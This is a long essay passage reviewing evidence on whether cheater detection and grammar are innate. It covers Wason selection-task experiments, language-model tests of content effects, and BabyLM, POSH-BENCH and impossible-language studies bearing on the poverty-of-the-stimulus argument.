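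Cheng and Holyoak tested an abstract permission rule, which said that to take action A, one must first satisfy precondition P. 61% of people chose correctly, compared with 19% for a rule about letters and numbers. Cosmides replied that even this rule resembles a social contract, since people usually need permission only for things they want. In another experiment, only 25% of people solved a problem with the rule that anyone wearing blue must be over 20. This is a permission rule, but wearing blue has no obvious benefit. The result favours Cosmides, although the rule is so odd that people might also fail to apply a learned schema to it.

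Dan Sperber, Francesco Cara and Vittorio Girotto argued in 1995 that people choose whichever cards seem relevant. A drinking law makes people think of underage drinkers, while a rule about D and 3 makes them think of a card with both. If so, people should also do well on a purely descriptive rule that brings the right kind of exception to mind, and the three researchers reported experiments in which people did. Fiddick, Cosmides and Tooby (2000) replied that people need specialised systems to interpret the rules in the first place.

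Fodor objected in 2000 that the easy and hard problems differ in their logic. People have to test whether a claim about cards is true, but a drinking law remains in force even if someone breaks it, so they only have to check whether the drinkers comply. *Deontic Logic for Human Reasoning* (2014) uses deontic logic, the formal logic of obligation and permission, to explain why people do better on problems about social contracts.

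Cosmides's experiments partly answer Fodor. The abstract rule was also an obligation, about how a clerk must mark documents, yet no more than a third of the students solved the puzzle with this rule in any of the four experiments. An obligation alone therefore does not make the puzzle easy, though the arbitrary codes may have made this version unusually hard.

### A brain injury and a test in the Amazon

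People also do well on *precaution rules*, which require anyone doing something dangerous to take a safety measure. Breaking these rules need not involve cheating, so people's success with them suggests a broader ability to reason about obligations. Fiddick, Cosmides and Tooby instead proposed a separate specialised system for managing hazards.

A patient known as R.M. provided some evidence for this proposal. In 2002 Valerie Stone, Cosmides, Tooby and colleagues reported that R.M., who had extensive damage to brain areas involved in social and emotional processing, solved 70% of precaution problems but only 39% of social contract problems. People without such damage did about equally well on both. That gap is hard to explain if people use one general schema or one deontic logic for both kinds of problem. But the evidence comes from a single patient, and brain injuries can also selectively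 impair reading, which is a learned skill.

In the same year, Lawrence Sugiyama, Tooby and Cosmides reported that the Shiwiar, who hunt and grow crops in the Ecuadorian Amazon, chose the cards that could reveal a cheater as reliably as Harvard students did. This makes it unlikely that the ability comes from Western schooling, but it does not show that the ability is innate, because exchange exists in every culture and children everywhere could learn about cheating from experience.

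Cosmides acknowledged in 1989 that the experiments could not directly test whether the mechanism was innate or learned. The case for innateness depended on whether general learning could plausibly produce the same results, and language models are relevant to that question.

### Language models and the card puzzle

Lampinen, Dasgupta and colleagues (2022), in *Language models show human-like content effects on reasoning tasks*, gave new versions of the puzzle to people and to five language models. All had to choose exactly two cards, so a random guess had a one in six chance of being right. People and three of the models did clearly better on realistic rules than on arbitrary ones, and the other two models showed a weaker advantage. People did poorly overall, and even the slowest 15%, who did best, beat chance only on the realistic rules.

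Lampinen and colleagues also found content effects in problems that don't involve exchange. For example, people usually see that this argument is invalid: all students read, some people who read are professors, therefore some students are professors. But they often accept an argument of the same form if it concludes that some students write essays, because that is easier to believe. The models made similar mistakes. A general tendency to mix logic with knowledge of the world could therefore explain part of the human result. *How Language Models Conflate Logical Validity with Plausibility* (2025) describes later work that found content effects in models across many rules of inference, but notes that their causes are still poorly understood.

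The most detailed recent test is by Abe, Ozeki and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation of Deontic Conditional Reasoning in Large Language Models*. They gave nine models 80 problems about obligations or prohibitions and 80 about descriptive rules. Every model did better on the obligations and prohibitions. These are some of the results when the models received no worked examples:

| Model | Obligations and prohibitions | Descriptions |
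|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b | 100% | 70% |
| Qwen3-14B | 97.5% | 52.5% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 77.5% | 38.8% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 62.5% | 52.5% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 17.5% | 12.5% |

These differences do not reproduce Cosmides's most specific finding. One of the rules was that if it is sunny, the guard is obliged to unlock the door. This is not a social contract, because nobody has to give something up in return for a benefit, so Cosmides's theory gives no reason to expect the rule to be easier. The results are closer to what Cheng and Holyoak or Fodor would predict. A better test of cheater detection would give models the reversed cassava rule with each of its two stories, and see whether they choose not-P and Q only when the story describes an exchange.

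Some of the models' success also comes from choosing cards that match the words of the rule, as people tend to do even when the rule contains a "not". If the rule is that a visitor *must* enter when a lamp is on, the person to check is one who stays out. If the rule is that a visitor *must not* enter, the person to check is one who goes in, so matching the rule's words gives the correct answer. The smaller gpt-oss model chose the correct second card in 55% of "must" problems and 95% of "must not" problems. Abe and colleagues concluded that this matching habit explained the models' errors better than a tendency to look for confirmation.

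Testing models on a famous puzzle is also a problem because textbooks and websites often print it with the answer. New wording prevents a model from repeating a memorised answer, but the model could still have learned the recipe "choose P and not-Q". A model that applied this recipe consistently would do well on every kind of rule, so the recipe alone does not explain the gap. But the training data may contain many more worked examples about drinking ages than about arbitrary symbols. Abe and colleagues left open how much this difference contributed.

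### An argument about learned and innate modules

The puzzle also came up in *Alexander and Yudkowsky on AGI goals*, an online dialogue between the writer Scott Alexander and the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky. Alexander suggested that children might acquire a lasting rule against stealing because adults keep catching them. Yudkowsky replied that people do better at detecting cheaters than at the abstract version of the puzzle, and that the conventional explanation is a built-in cheater detector. He considered this evidence that people are not blank slates.

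One commenter thought people instead rely on common sense when a rule is predictable. Cosmides and Tooby had used statements such as "If a person goes to Boston, then he takes the subway" to try to rule out familiarity as an explanation. The commenter objected that the words are familiar, but nobody could guess the rule from its topic, as they could guess one about alcohol and age. The commenter predicted that people would also do well on a rule against touching a hot stove. That seems likely given how well they do on precaution rules, but evolutionary psychologists could attribute that success to a system for managing hazards.

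Another commenter tried this on text-davinci-003, an OpenAI model from 2022. The model failed a standard version of the puzzle ten times out of ten and solved a stove version nine times out of ten. But the stove question was which cards to turn over to see whether anyone had a hand on a hot stove. That wording describes the violation directly, without an "if", so the model did not have to work out what would break the rule. The comparison is therefore poor evidence of a content effect.

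Another commenter had the impression that machine learning had "basically disproven" the argument that these results require a separate cheater-detection module, and expected GPT models to develop modules of their own. The image model CLIP, for example, has a unit that responds to Spider-Man, though nobody programmed it to. Another participant pointed out that whether a mind has modules is a different question from whether those modules evolved. If the genome builds one large learning algorithm, the adult mind may or may not end up divided into modules, and either result is compatible with general learning.

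The reply is right, and the same distinction limits what R.M.'s injury can show about innateness. The commenter can reasonably conclude from machine learning that an innate module is no longer the only possible explanation, but not that people lack one.

### How much a human-like pattern can show

An example with invented figures shows how findings from language models could change the strength of the evidence for an innate cheater detector. Suppose we start by thinking that an innate detector and general learning are equally likely explanations. If the human results have a 90% chance of occurring with an innate detector and a 10% chance with general learning, the probability of an innate detector rises to 0.9 / (0.9 + 0.1) = 90%. If the findings from models lead us to raise the 10% to 60%, the probability is only 0.9 / (0.9 + 0.6) = 60%. The human results still favour an innate detector,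 but much less strongly.

How far to revise the figure depends on how the models acquired the pattern. Lampinen and colleagues suggest that the models may have copied people's mistakes from text, in which case an evolved mechanism in the people who wrote it could still be the original cause. They also suggest that both people and models may have learned that believable conclusions are usually true, which makes content a useful guide. Only the second possibility would show that general learning can produce the effect without copying it from people.

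In *LLMs model how humans induce logically structured rules*, Loo, Pavlick and Feiman (2025) draw a stronger conclusion from a different task. People and models had to work out the meaning of an invented word, such as "wudsy", from examples of coloured shapes. The models matched human behaviour at least as well as the best earlier programs, which had built-in logical concepts. Loo and colleagues argue that language models may offer a new theory of how people represent logical concepts. They also warn that when people and models make the same reasoning errors, the causes may differ.

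Researchers could train two otherwise identical models, one on ordinary text and one on text without passages in which people look for cheaters or explain how to catch them. If the second model still solved the reversed cassava problem, it could not have done so by copying such passages. If only the first model solved it, the ability would depend on those passages, and researchers would still have to explain how people first acquired it.

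## The poverty of the stimulus in language

Researchers have already run this kind of experiment on grammar. They can list the sentences that would reveal a rule, delete them from a model's training text, and see whether the model still learns the rule. The experiments test Noam Chomsky's argument that children hear too little to learn grammar through general-purpose learning alone, which linguists call the argument from the *poverty of the stimulus*.

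### The argument in five steps

Yang, Bisazza and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Assessment of the Poverty of the Stimulus Argument*, set the argument out roughly as follows:

1. A child learning a language has to find the right generalisation among many possible ones.
2. The sentences the child hears are finite, noisy and sometimes misleading, and they fit most of these possibilities.
3. Children reliably arrive at the right generalisation anyway.
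4. It is not obvious how a purely domain-general procedure could do this with the same sentences.
5. Children must therefore have innate biases that are specific to language.

Chomsky called these biases Universal Grammar. The fourth step, as stated here, is too weak to support the conclusion, which requires that no domain-general procedure could succeed. A solution may be "not obvious" only because researchers haven't thought of it yet.

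Cosmides and Tooby treated Chomsky's argument as a case of their own argument about unobservable regularities. Infants cannot observe which grammars are possible for human beings, just as a sister cannot observe how much weight to put on her brother's interests. They listed facts that selection could have built into the mind, including that human speech conforms to Universal Grammar, that snakes are often venomous, and that things that move by themselves are usually animals.

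The sister's relatives gain by misleading her, but a child learning English is surrounded by people who follow its rules and have no reason to teach different ones. Every sentence they speak is a sample of the behaviour the child has to learn, so the argument depends on how much information those samples contain.

Tooby and Cosmides made a similar argument about the meanings of words. A child who hears "cup" could take it to mean the handle, the porcelain or a cup of tea. But young children tend to assume that a new word names a whole object and applies to other objects of the same type. Tooby and Cosmides thought that children could not learn their first words unless they already shared such assumptions with adults. That is plausible, but a tendency to notice whole objects would be useful for many things besides language.

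### Two rules for asking a question

The standard example is the yes-or-no question, which English forms by moving an auxiliary (a verb such as "can", "will" or "is") to the front of the sentence. The simplest cases fit at least two rules, one that moves the first auxiliary in the sentence and one that moves the auxiliary of the main clause.

| Statement | Moving the first auxiliary | Moving the main auxiliary |
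|---|---|---|
| The dog will bark. | Will the dog bark? | Will the dog bark? |
| The dog that can swim will bark. | Can the dog that swim will bark? | Will the dog that can swim bark? |

A learner can follow the first rule by going through the words in order. The second requires grouping words into phrases and recognising "the dog that can swim" as a single unit. Only questions like the one in the second row show which rule is right. Chomsky argued that children rarely or never hear such questions, yet choose the rule that depends on structure.

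Children take time to master these questions. Yang and colleagues cite a 1987 experiment by Stephen Crain and Mineharu Nakayama, in which children aged about three to four and a half got 38% of them right. Those aged about four and a half to nearly six got 80% right.

### How rare the evidence is

In 2002 the linguists Geoffrey Pullum and Barbara Scholz challenged the assumption that children almost never hear the decisive sentences. They objected that linguists kept repeating this claim without counting such sentences, and they found relevant questions in *Wall Street Journal* articles, including "Is what I'm doing in the shareholders' best interest?" The matching statement begins "What I'm doing is", so a rule that moves the first auxiliary to the front would have moved the "am" in "I'm" instead of "is".

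Speech to toddlers differs from financial journalism, however. In a reply the same year, Julie Anne Legate and Charles Yang counted sentences in speech to children and found that fewer than 0.1% were of the decisive kind. They thought this should be compared with the evidence for other rules that children learn at about the same age, which was more than ten times as common. In the child-scale collection of text that Yang and colleagues built, 0.22% of sentences were decisive.

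Even a small percentage of what a child hears can be a lot of sentences. Suppose a child hears 10 million words a year in sentences averaging five words, or 2 million sentences. If 0.05% of them are decisive, the child hears 1,000 decisive sentences a year. The evidence is scarce, but it exists, so defenders of the argument have to show that a general learner could not make use of so little.

A learner can also use *indirect evidence*, meaning examples of related constructions. A child who has never heard the question about the dog may still have heard "The dog that can swim is ours" and "I saw the dog that can swim". Both suggest that "the dog that can swim" is a single unit, which a learner must recognize to apply the main-auxiliary rule.

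### What Gold's theorem proves

In 1967, the computer scientist E. Mark Gold published a theorem that people often cite as proof that general-purpose learners can't learn grammar. In Gold's model, a learner hears grammatical sentences one at a time, with no corrections, and guesses the language after each. It succeeds if, whatever order the sentences come in, it eventually names the right language and never changes its answer after that. Gold proved that no learner can succeed for every language in a family that contains all finite languages and at least one infinite one.

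A language with only one word, "ha", shows why. Language 1 contains the sentence "ha", language 2 contains "ha" and "ha ha", and so on. An infinite language allows any number of repetitions. Suppose that a learner can succeed with every finite language:

1. A speaker repeats "ha" until the learner names language 1, as it eventually must.
2. The speaker then repeats "ha ha" until the learner names language 2.
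3. The speaker goes on to "ha ha ha", and continues in this way forever.

The speaker is producing sentences from the infinite language, but the learner never settles on it. If a learner instead guessed the infinite language early and the true language were finite, nothing it heard would ever reveal the mistake.

The theorem therefore proves that a learner needs some restriction, either on the languages it considers or on how it receives the sentences. It does not prove that human languages form a family of this kind, or that the restriction has to be about grammar. Restricting the data can be enough. *Why Linguistics Will Thrive in the 21st Century* (Kodner, Payne and Heinz, 2023) explains that Gold also proved that all computable languages are learnable if a certain kind of computable function generates the order of the sentences. Kodner, Payne and Heinz add that every method they know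 of for learning all computable languages needs an unrealistic amount of time and data.

Learning theory and the no-free-lunch theorems both support the claim that learners need a bias. Kodner and colleagues conclude that learning theory also firmly supports the poverty-of-the-stimulus argument, but a preference for simple patterns of any kind is a bias too, so the mathematics does not settle whether children need one specific to language.

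Gold's model also gives the learner no way to use silence as evidence, because a speaker may delay any sentence for as long as he likes. Real speakers are more predictable. Suppose a possible rule allows a construction that people would use once in every 1,000 sentences. If the rule is right, the chance of hearing 10,000 sentences without the construction is

0.999¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.00005

A learner that predicts what people will say can therefore become confident that the rule is wrong, even if nobody corrects the learner. Language models learn in this way from what people don't say. Any probability a model gives to words that never appear leaves less for the words that do, which raises its prediction loss.

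### Piantadosi's case against Chomsky

Chomsky's doubts about statistics went back to 1957, when he compared "Colorless green ideas sleep furiously" with the same words in reverse order. Only the first is grammatical, but probably neither had ever occurred in English. He concluded that any statistical model would have to reject both equally. Futrell and Mahowald (2025) report in *How Linguistics Learned to Stop Worrying and Love the Language Models* that in 2015 a group of linguists still maintained that statistical methods without built-in formal structures could not tell "How many cars did they ask if the mechanics fixed?" from "How many mechanics did they ask if fixed the cars?"

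A language model can give an ungrammatical sentence a higher probability than a grammatical one. GPT-2 (2019) gives the ungrammatical "Snails died the old" a probability of about 2⁻⁴⁹ and the grammatical "The ancient crustaceans expired" about 2⁻⁵⁵, because the second sentence's words are rarer. Researchers therefore use *minimal pairs*, two sentences that differ only in the feature they want to test. After "The keys to the cabinet", for example, a model should give "are" a higher probability than "is", although the nearest noun is singular. Futrell and Mahowald report that in a test of such sentences, GPT-2 always preferred the right verb for plural subjects and did so 79% of the time for singular ones. People chose the right verb 85% of the time.

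In *Modern language models refute Chomsky's approach to language* (2024), the psychologist Steven Piantadosi drew on successes of this kind to argue that the models are genuine theories of language, and that they learned grammar without the methods that some linguists considered necessary. In his view, this undermines strong claims that language is innate. According to Kodner and colleagues, he described the models' architecture as "relatively unconstrained" and expected that methods for training them on very small datasets would "inevitably improve".

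### The replies to Piantadosi

The linguist Roni Katzir, in *Why Large Language Models Are Poor Theories of Human Linguistic Cognition*, rejected the claim that language models are better theories of human language than those of Chomsky's tradition. With Danny Fox, he later argued that people who make grammatical mistakes still have error-free knowledge of grammar, whereas a network has only its fallible performance. Futrell and Mahowald reply that linguists don't observe this knowledge directly in people either, but infer it from what people say and which sentences they judge acceptable, and can make the same inference about a network.

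Kodner and colleagues raised a more serious problem, the amount of text the models need. Children hear at most about 10 million words a year. At around age three, most know fewer than 1,000 words, yet their sentences largely follow the rules of their language. GPT-3 trained on 300 billion tokens, which would take about 30,000 years to hear at a child's rate. On this argument, a large model's success shows nothing about whether a general learner could manage with what a child hears.

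The objection is right about children, but it makes the argument depend on how much language a learner hears. The claim that general learning could never produce a grammar becomes the claim that it could not do so from about 50 million words, the amount a child may have heard by age five.

Kodner and colleagues also doubted that small models would improve much, because most of the field was trying to improve performance by using more data. If small models did succeed, they argued, it would be because someone had built in suitable biases, and they suggested that such biases would be some form of Universal Grammar. This stretches the term too far, because Chomsky's claim is about constraints specific to language, and a bias that also helped a network recognise images or predict the weather would not be specific to language. Whether the architecture of current models already contains something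 closer to a language-specific bias is a separate question.

### The BabyLM challenges

In 2023, researchers began a yearly competition to find out how much a model can learn from about as many words as a child encounters. They did so because, according to *Findings of the BabyLM Challenge* (2025), children need fewer than 100 million words to learn a language, while large models typically need 1,000 to 10,000 times as many. Entrants train a model on at most 10 million or 100 million words. They can use their own collection of text or the organisers', which includes speech to children, film subtitles, children's books and simplified encyclopedia articles.

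The main grammar test is BLiMP, which has 67 sets of 1,000 minimal pairs, such as "Mary likes her bike" and "Mary like her bike". Individual people choose the expected sentence close to 90% of the time. *A retrospective analysis on the use of LLMs* (Bazin, Barberousse and Yvon, 2026) reviews these and similar experiments and reports that the best model scored 81% after training on 10 million words and 86% after training on 100 million. This model, GPT-BERT, came from the second challenge, which *Findings of the Second BabyLM Challenge* (2024) describes as an effort to close the data-efficiency gap between people and machines.

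GPT-BERT learns both to predict the next word and to fill in words missing from the middle of a passage. A GPT-2 model that only predicted the next word scored 75% after training on 100 million words. The two models also differed in their design and training text, so the added task may not explain all of the improvement. But filling in missing words is as general a procedure as predicting the next one, and the result suggests that changes with no grammatical content can make a learner more efficient.

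Charpentier, Choshen and colleagues (2025), in *Findings of the Third BabyLM Challenge*, reported on 32 further models:

- Some models with 100 million words or fewer came close on BLiMP to a version of Llama, a large language model, with 70 billion weights.
- New architectures and training tasks worked best. The most popular approach was to arrange the training text in a helpful order, such as from simple to complex, but it was less effective.
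- With 100 million words, no entry beat the organisers' baselines, which included retrained versions of GPT-BERT.
- On a test of the past tense of invented verbs, such as "veed", models made no progress over the first 10 to 50 million words and then began to improve.

Small models therefore find the past tense hard at first, but more data is enough to get them started.

These competitions favour the models in some ways. The third challenge allowed ten passes through the training text, so a model with 100 million words could train on a billion in total, about 20 times what a child hears by the age of five. The organisers of an earlier round defended repetition, arguing that people can remember what they have heard and learn from it again. Bazin and colleagues reply that this assumes a lot about how children learn. A model that fills in gaps can also use the words on both sides, which a child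 listening to speech cannot.

The models also lack advantages that children have, such as sight and conversation. But blind children learn to talk, so sight cannot be essential. So far, neither pictures nor feedback from a larger model has produced better results than ordinary text. Gul, Cotterell and colleagues (2026) announced in *BabyLM Turns 4 and Goes Multilingual* that the fourth challenge, in 2026, would extend the competition to Dutch and Chinese.

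High scores on BLiMP do not settle the dispute, because many of its pairs test rules for which children hear plenty of evidence. Models do worse on the constructions that linguists cite in poverty-of-the-stimulus arguments. Bazin and colleagues describe a 2024 study by Katzir, Nur Lan and Emmanuel Chemla that used sentences such as "Which article did you file without reading?", where one question word fills two gaps. Models trained on about 10 million words from conversations with children could hardly tell such sentences from ungrammatical ones.

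### POSH-BENCH

Yang and colleagues designed POSH-BENCH to test these harder constructions with a realistic amount of text. It covers four phenomena:

| Phenomenon | Grammatical | Ungrammatical |
|---|---|---|
| Question formation | Will the dog that can swim bark? | Can the dog that swim will bark? |
| Islands | Who did he trust after seeing Jack? | Who did he trust Jack after seeing? |
| Binding | The boy said the girl likes herself. | The boy said the girl likes himself. |
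| "Wanna" | When do you wanna laugh? | Who do you wanna laugh? |

An *island* is a part of a sentence that a question word cannot move out of, such as "after seeing Jack". *Binding* rules determine whom a word like "herself" can refer to, which must be someone in the same clause. Under the "wanna" rule, English speakers can ask "Who do you want to laugh?", but they cannot shorten "want to" to "wanna" when the question is about who will do the laughing. The benchmark divides the four phenomena into nine types, with 500 minimal pairs of each.

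The researchers trained models on 10, 30, 50 and 100 million words. The three smaller amounts cover most estimates of what a child hears by age five, and about three-quarters of that text was transcribed speech. The researchers removed from these three collections all the direct evidence they could identify for the four phenomena, including every question that would distinguish the two auxiliary rules. They left the 100-million-word collection unfiltered because it represents the experience of a much older child.

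The table shows how often transformers gave the grammatical sentence the higher probability. Random guessing would score 50%. The last column shows the scores of a much simpler model that predicts each word from only the four words before it.

| Phenomenon | 10 million, filtered | 30 million, filtered | 50 million, filtered | 100 million, unfiltered | Four-word context, 50 million, filtered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
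| Islands | 68% | 72% | 72% | 82% | 61% |
| Question formation | 56% | 55% | 54% | 52% | 57% |
| Binding | 53% | 58% | 65% | 73% | 43% |
| "Wanna" | 78% | 70% | 85% | 92% | 75% |

Yang and colleagues stress that transformers scored above chance on all four phenomena after only 10 million words, without direct evidence. But scoring above chance is a weak test, because the simple model, which cannot represent clauses, did better than the transformers on question formation at every size and about as well on "wanna" at 10 million words. The sentences in the "wanna" example differ only in their first word, so a model might do well partly because one opening is more common than the other.

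The results for islands and binding are better evidence of grammatical learning. The transformers scored well above the simple model on both, and by 50 million words the gap on binding was 22 percentage points. A learner can therefore gain some knowledge of structure from indirect evidence in a realistic amount of text.

Question formation, the most famous example, is the models' clearest failure. After training on 100 million words, their score was not reliably different from chance. Scarcity of direct evidence does not seem to be the main reason. When the researchers restored the decisive sentences at their natural rate, the score at 50 million words rose only from 53.8% to 54.1%. Transformers trained on ordinary Wikipedia articles did somewhat better but still poorly, at about 60%. Children somehow make better use of the decisive sentences, or of indirect evidence, than these models do.

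Yang and colleagues compared the models with children in earlier studies. Children's accuracy on one type of island rose from 55% at ages three to four to 93% at ages four to five. On binding, it rose from 58% at about four to 89% at about six, while the transformers reached only 73% after training on 100 million words. The tasks were too different for an exact comparison. A model choosing between two sentences will guess correctly half the time, but a child who has to produce a whole question will almost never get it right by guessing. The 38% that Crain and Nakayama's younger children scored is therefore more impressive than the models' 56%.

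### Adding biases to the models

If children are more efficient because they have the right biases, building similar biases into a model might close the gap. Yang and colleagues tried three with 10 million words of filtered text:

- They first trained a model on strings of matching brackets, which gave it practice with structures inside other structures.
- They used grammatical diagrams of the training sentences to steer a model's attention towards words that were closely connected in the sentence's structure.
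- They made a model concentrate on nearby words at first and gradually relaxed this limit, to imitate a young child's growing memory.

On broad tests of grammar such as BLiMP, the diagrams helped most, followed by the memory limit. On POSH-BENCH, the differences were smaller and less consistent. The diagrams helped with question formation and binding but not with islands, while brackets combined with the memory limit helped with islands. None of the biases consistently closed the gap with children.

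This is some evidence against the idea that a learner needs only a head start on grammatical structure, since the diagrams supplied a great deal of that structure. But it is weak evidence against Universal Grammar, because the researchers supplied the structure in only one way, to a small model, and the same information might help more in another form.

### Which step fails

The fourth step fails if it means no domain-general procedure could learn these rules. GPT-2 was trained on 40 gigabytes of text, or several billion words, and scored 95% on islands and 79% on question formation. GPT-5.4, a far larger model, scored above 90% on all nine sentence types in POSH-BENCH. Innate syntax is therefore not the only possible source of such generalisations.

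The argument is harder to judge if it concerns only the words a child hears. Bazin and colleagues argue that current models do not refute this version, because none consistently reaches human performance when trained on a human amount of text. They add that the models do not show that Universal Grammar is necessary either. Yang and colleagues are more willing to count partial success against the argument. Their results for islands and binding show that a general learner can get further on indirect evidence than many linguists expected, but partial success does not explain how children get nearly everything right.

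It is still unclear how children learn language from so little input. Innate knowledge of grammar could explain it, but so could a more efficient general learning procedure, better use of conversation and context, or biases that evolved for something other than language. The failures of today's small models do not show which explanation is right, just as the past-tense failures of earlier networks did not show that a learner needs built-in grammar. To show that children need innate grammar, linguists would have to explain why no improvement to general-purpose learning could make a learner efficient enough, and BabyLM's entrants have already found some improvements that help.

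## Whether language models count as general learners

The grammar scores of GPT-2 and GPT-5.4 count against innate grammar only if the networks started without a built-in bias toward human grammar. Their weights began as random numbers, but engineers chose the architecture, which may happen to suit human language.

### Four meanings of "general learner"

Chemla and Nefdt (2024), in *No Such Thing as a General Learner*, argue that language models do not qualify as general learners in any reasonable sense. They discuss several meanings of the term:

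- A learner with no bias at all. No such learner exists, as the no-free-lunch theorems imply.
- A learner that could acquire any language with enough training. It might still find some languages much harder than others.
- A "vanilla" learner, which a researcher could take off the shelf without selecting it for the task.
- A learner that acquires language in the same way as everything else.

Architecture affects what a network learns. Chemla and Nefdt cite a 2021 experiment that gave different networks the same ambiguous examples. Transformers, and older recurrent networks with an attention mechanism, seemed to infer rules based on hierarchical structure, while convolutional networks and recurrent networks without attention inferred rules based on word order. Learners of English face the same choice between rules when forming questions, so attention may favour the kind of rule that Chomsky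 considered innate. But computer programs and plans also have hierarchical structure, so this bias need not be specific to language. It also can't be very strong, because transformers score barely above chance on question formation in POSH-BENCH.

### Selection for success on language

Chemla and Nefdt argue mainly that two kinds of optimisation produce a language model. Gradient descent adjusts the weights of one network. Laboratories also compare many designs on benchmarks and develop the best ones further, much as natural selection favours the fittest. Chemla and Nefdt estimate that researchers have tested millions of models. When models fail on some construction, researchers try to correct the failure in the next generation. To refute nativism, they argue, researchers would have to pick learners at random from those with no bias specific to language, and show that these learn as people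 do from the input people get.

That standard is too strict for the claim that no general learner could acquire grammar. A single example refutes this claim, however long engineers took to find it. A difficult search would show that good general learners are rare, not that they contain grammar. The question is whether the chosen design has any content specific to language. A programmer can write a basic transformer in a few hundred lines of code, none of which mentions nouns, clauses or questions. The code could still favour human grammar indirectly, especially in models such as GPT-BERT, whose designers were competing on tests that included BLiMP.

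### Transformers outside language

The transformer works well on more than language, which suggests that its biases don't mainly suit language. Google researchers introduced it in 2017 for translation. In 2020 another Google team cut pictures into small squares and treated each square as a token. With enough training images, an almost unchanged transformer could match the best convolutional networks at image recognition. Biologists use transformers that treat a protein as a sequence of amino acids. DeepMind's Gato (2022) used a single set of weights to play Atari games, caption images and control a robot arm.

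These successes are good evidence that the transformer's useful biases are mostly general. They aren't conclusive, because a design could contain a bias that helps with grammar and does no harm elsewhere. The reverse experiment, selecting a design only for its performance on images or proteins and then training it on text, would be more informative. Chemla and Nefdt mention that convolutional networks, which researchers had mainly used for vision, have made a comeback in language tasks. They take this as a sign that engineers still choose a design for each purpose, but it also suggests that a design doesn't have to come from language research to learn language.

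They also object that a large network could contain two independent subnetworks and a mechanism that directs each input to the right one, so it might process text and images in quite different ways. That would make the trained network specialised, but not the training procedure.

### Training as evolution

In *The Darwinian mind of the machine*, the linguists Marc van Oostendorp and Roberta D'Alessandro (2026) argue that pretraining should be compared to evolution and not called "learning". They define learning as depending entirely on experience. In maturation, experience triggers the growth of an innate language faculty, and in evolution, populations adapt over generations. In their comparison, the possible settings of the weights correspond to a population, the training text to an environment, prediction error to selection pressure, and the architecture to a "digital genome". On this view,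 a trained model may have evolved something like the Universal Grammar that children are born with, so its training cannot show whether children learn a language or mature into it.

The comparison between pretraining and evolution has a serious flaw. Mutations arise regardless of whether they are useful, and natural selection works because some individuals leave more offspring than others. Gradient descent instead changes a single network in a direction calculated to reduce its error. A trained model has also learned things no newborn knows, such as English vocabulary and the capital of France, so pretraining seems to correspond to both evolution and childhood learning.

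This makes a network with random weights a poor comparison for a child. If a small model fails to learn a rule from 10 million words, the child's advantage may come from evolution, either as innate grammar or as a more efficient way of learning.

Van Oostendorp and D'Alessandro predict that a trained model will learn an unfamiliar human language from relatively little data but struggle with an invented language that violates Universal Grammar. Researchers could test this, but most experiments so far have trained new networks on such invented languages from scratch.

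### How to build an impossible language

Chomsky and others have claimed that language models learn languages that are impossible for people as easily as real ones, and so we cannot learn anything about human language from them. People do seem to find some invented rules very hard to learn. Chemla and Nefdt describe a 1993 study in which neither Christopher, a man with an exceptional talent for languages, nor the comparison groups could learn rules that ignored sentence structure.

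*Mission: Impossible Language Models* (Kallini, Papadimitriou and colleagues, 2024) tested the claim by applying such rules to English text from the BabyLM challenge. The table shows the main kinds of rule, including one that later studies added, with each word counted as one token.

| Rule | "The dog chases two small cats today" becomes |
|---|---|
| Random shuffle, different for every sentence | small dog today The two chases cats |
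| Swap each pair of neighbours (added later) | dog The two chases cats small today |
| Even positions first, then odd, counting from zero | The chases small today dog two cats |
| Reverse everything | today cats small two chases dog The |
| Reverse everything after a random marker, R | The dog chases R today cats small two |
| Put the verb's singular marker, S, four words later | The dog chase two small cats today S |

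Other versions shuffled the words of all sentences of the same length in the same way, or shuffled words only within stretches of three, five or ten tokens.

The researchers trained small GPT-2 models five times on each version and measured their *perplexity* on new sentences. Perplexity is the exponential of the average prediction loss. A loss of 3 nats gives a perplexity of about 20, meaning the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing among 20 equally likely tokens.

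The random shuffle produced the highest perplexity, followed by the fixed shuffles of whole sentences. Shuffles within short stretches produced lower perplexity, and ordinary English produced the lowest. The models also learned the counting rule, but they predicted the displaced marker less well than one that came straight after the verb. The differences in perplexity were much smaller with the reversed and counting languages.

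Of these comparisons, only those with reversible rules can reveal a bias in the learner. Seven different words have 7! = 5,040 possible orders, so a random shuffle can add up to ln 5,040 ≈ 8.5 nats to a sentence, or 1.2 nats per word. That would more than triple the perplexity even for a perfect learner. A reversible rule adds no such uncertainty, so a learner that had fully mastered it would have the same total loss on each sentence as in English.

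Kallini and colleagues suggest that the bias they found is towards *information locality*, the tendency for words that help predict one another to be close together. This explains why longer shuffles did more harm. It also makes the result less relevant to Universal Grammar, because neighbouring parts of a picture or a melody help predict one another too.

### Tests in other languages

Yang, Aoyama and colleagues (2025), in *Anything Goes?*, extended the experiment to 12 languages, using translations of the same sentences. In 11 of them, the real version had lower perplexity than all of its altered versions throughout training. In Italian, swapping neighbouring tokens made the language very slightly easier, but the difference was not statistically significant. Comparisons between languages were less clear, as real Russian, Turkish and Arabic were harder for the models than English shuffled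 in groups of three. A program that used perplexity to separate real languages from impossible ones scored 0.75, where 1 would be perfect.

Ziv, Lan and Chemla (2025), in *Biasless Language Models Learn Unnaturally*, reached the opposite verdict. They trained GPT-2 on Wikipedia text in nine languages and applied six changes to each, which gave 54 comparisons. The real language was easier in 28 of them, about what coin tosses would produce (p = 0.892). The results depended strongly on the change:

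- When they swapped neighbouring tokens, the real version was easier in eight of the nine languages.
- When they reversed whole sentences, it was easier in only two.
- When they swapped only the first and third tokens of each sentence, it was again easier in only two.

They also found that perplexity varied more from one language to another than between the real and altered versions of the same language.

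### Why the verdicts differ

Part of the disagreement is about which changes to test. Severe shuffles separate words that help predict one another, while full reversal keeps all neighbours together and swapping two tokens leaves most of the sentence unchanged. A learner biased towards locality should find the shuffles hard and the other two fairly easy, which is roughly what both sides observed. *Studies with impossible languages falsify LMs as models of human language* (2025), a commentary on Futrell and Mahowald, argues that models learn many impossible languages just as well as real ones, and that the difficult ones are simply more complex or random.

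The groups also counted differently. Ziv and colleagues' test uses only the direction of each difference, so a tiny gap counts as much as a large one. Many of their learning curves almost coincided, and they seem to have trained each model only once, so some of the 54 directions may be due to chance. Their test is good evidence against a consistent preference for real languages, but it could miss a strong preference that appears only with certain changes.

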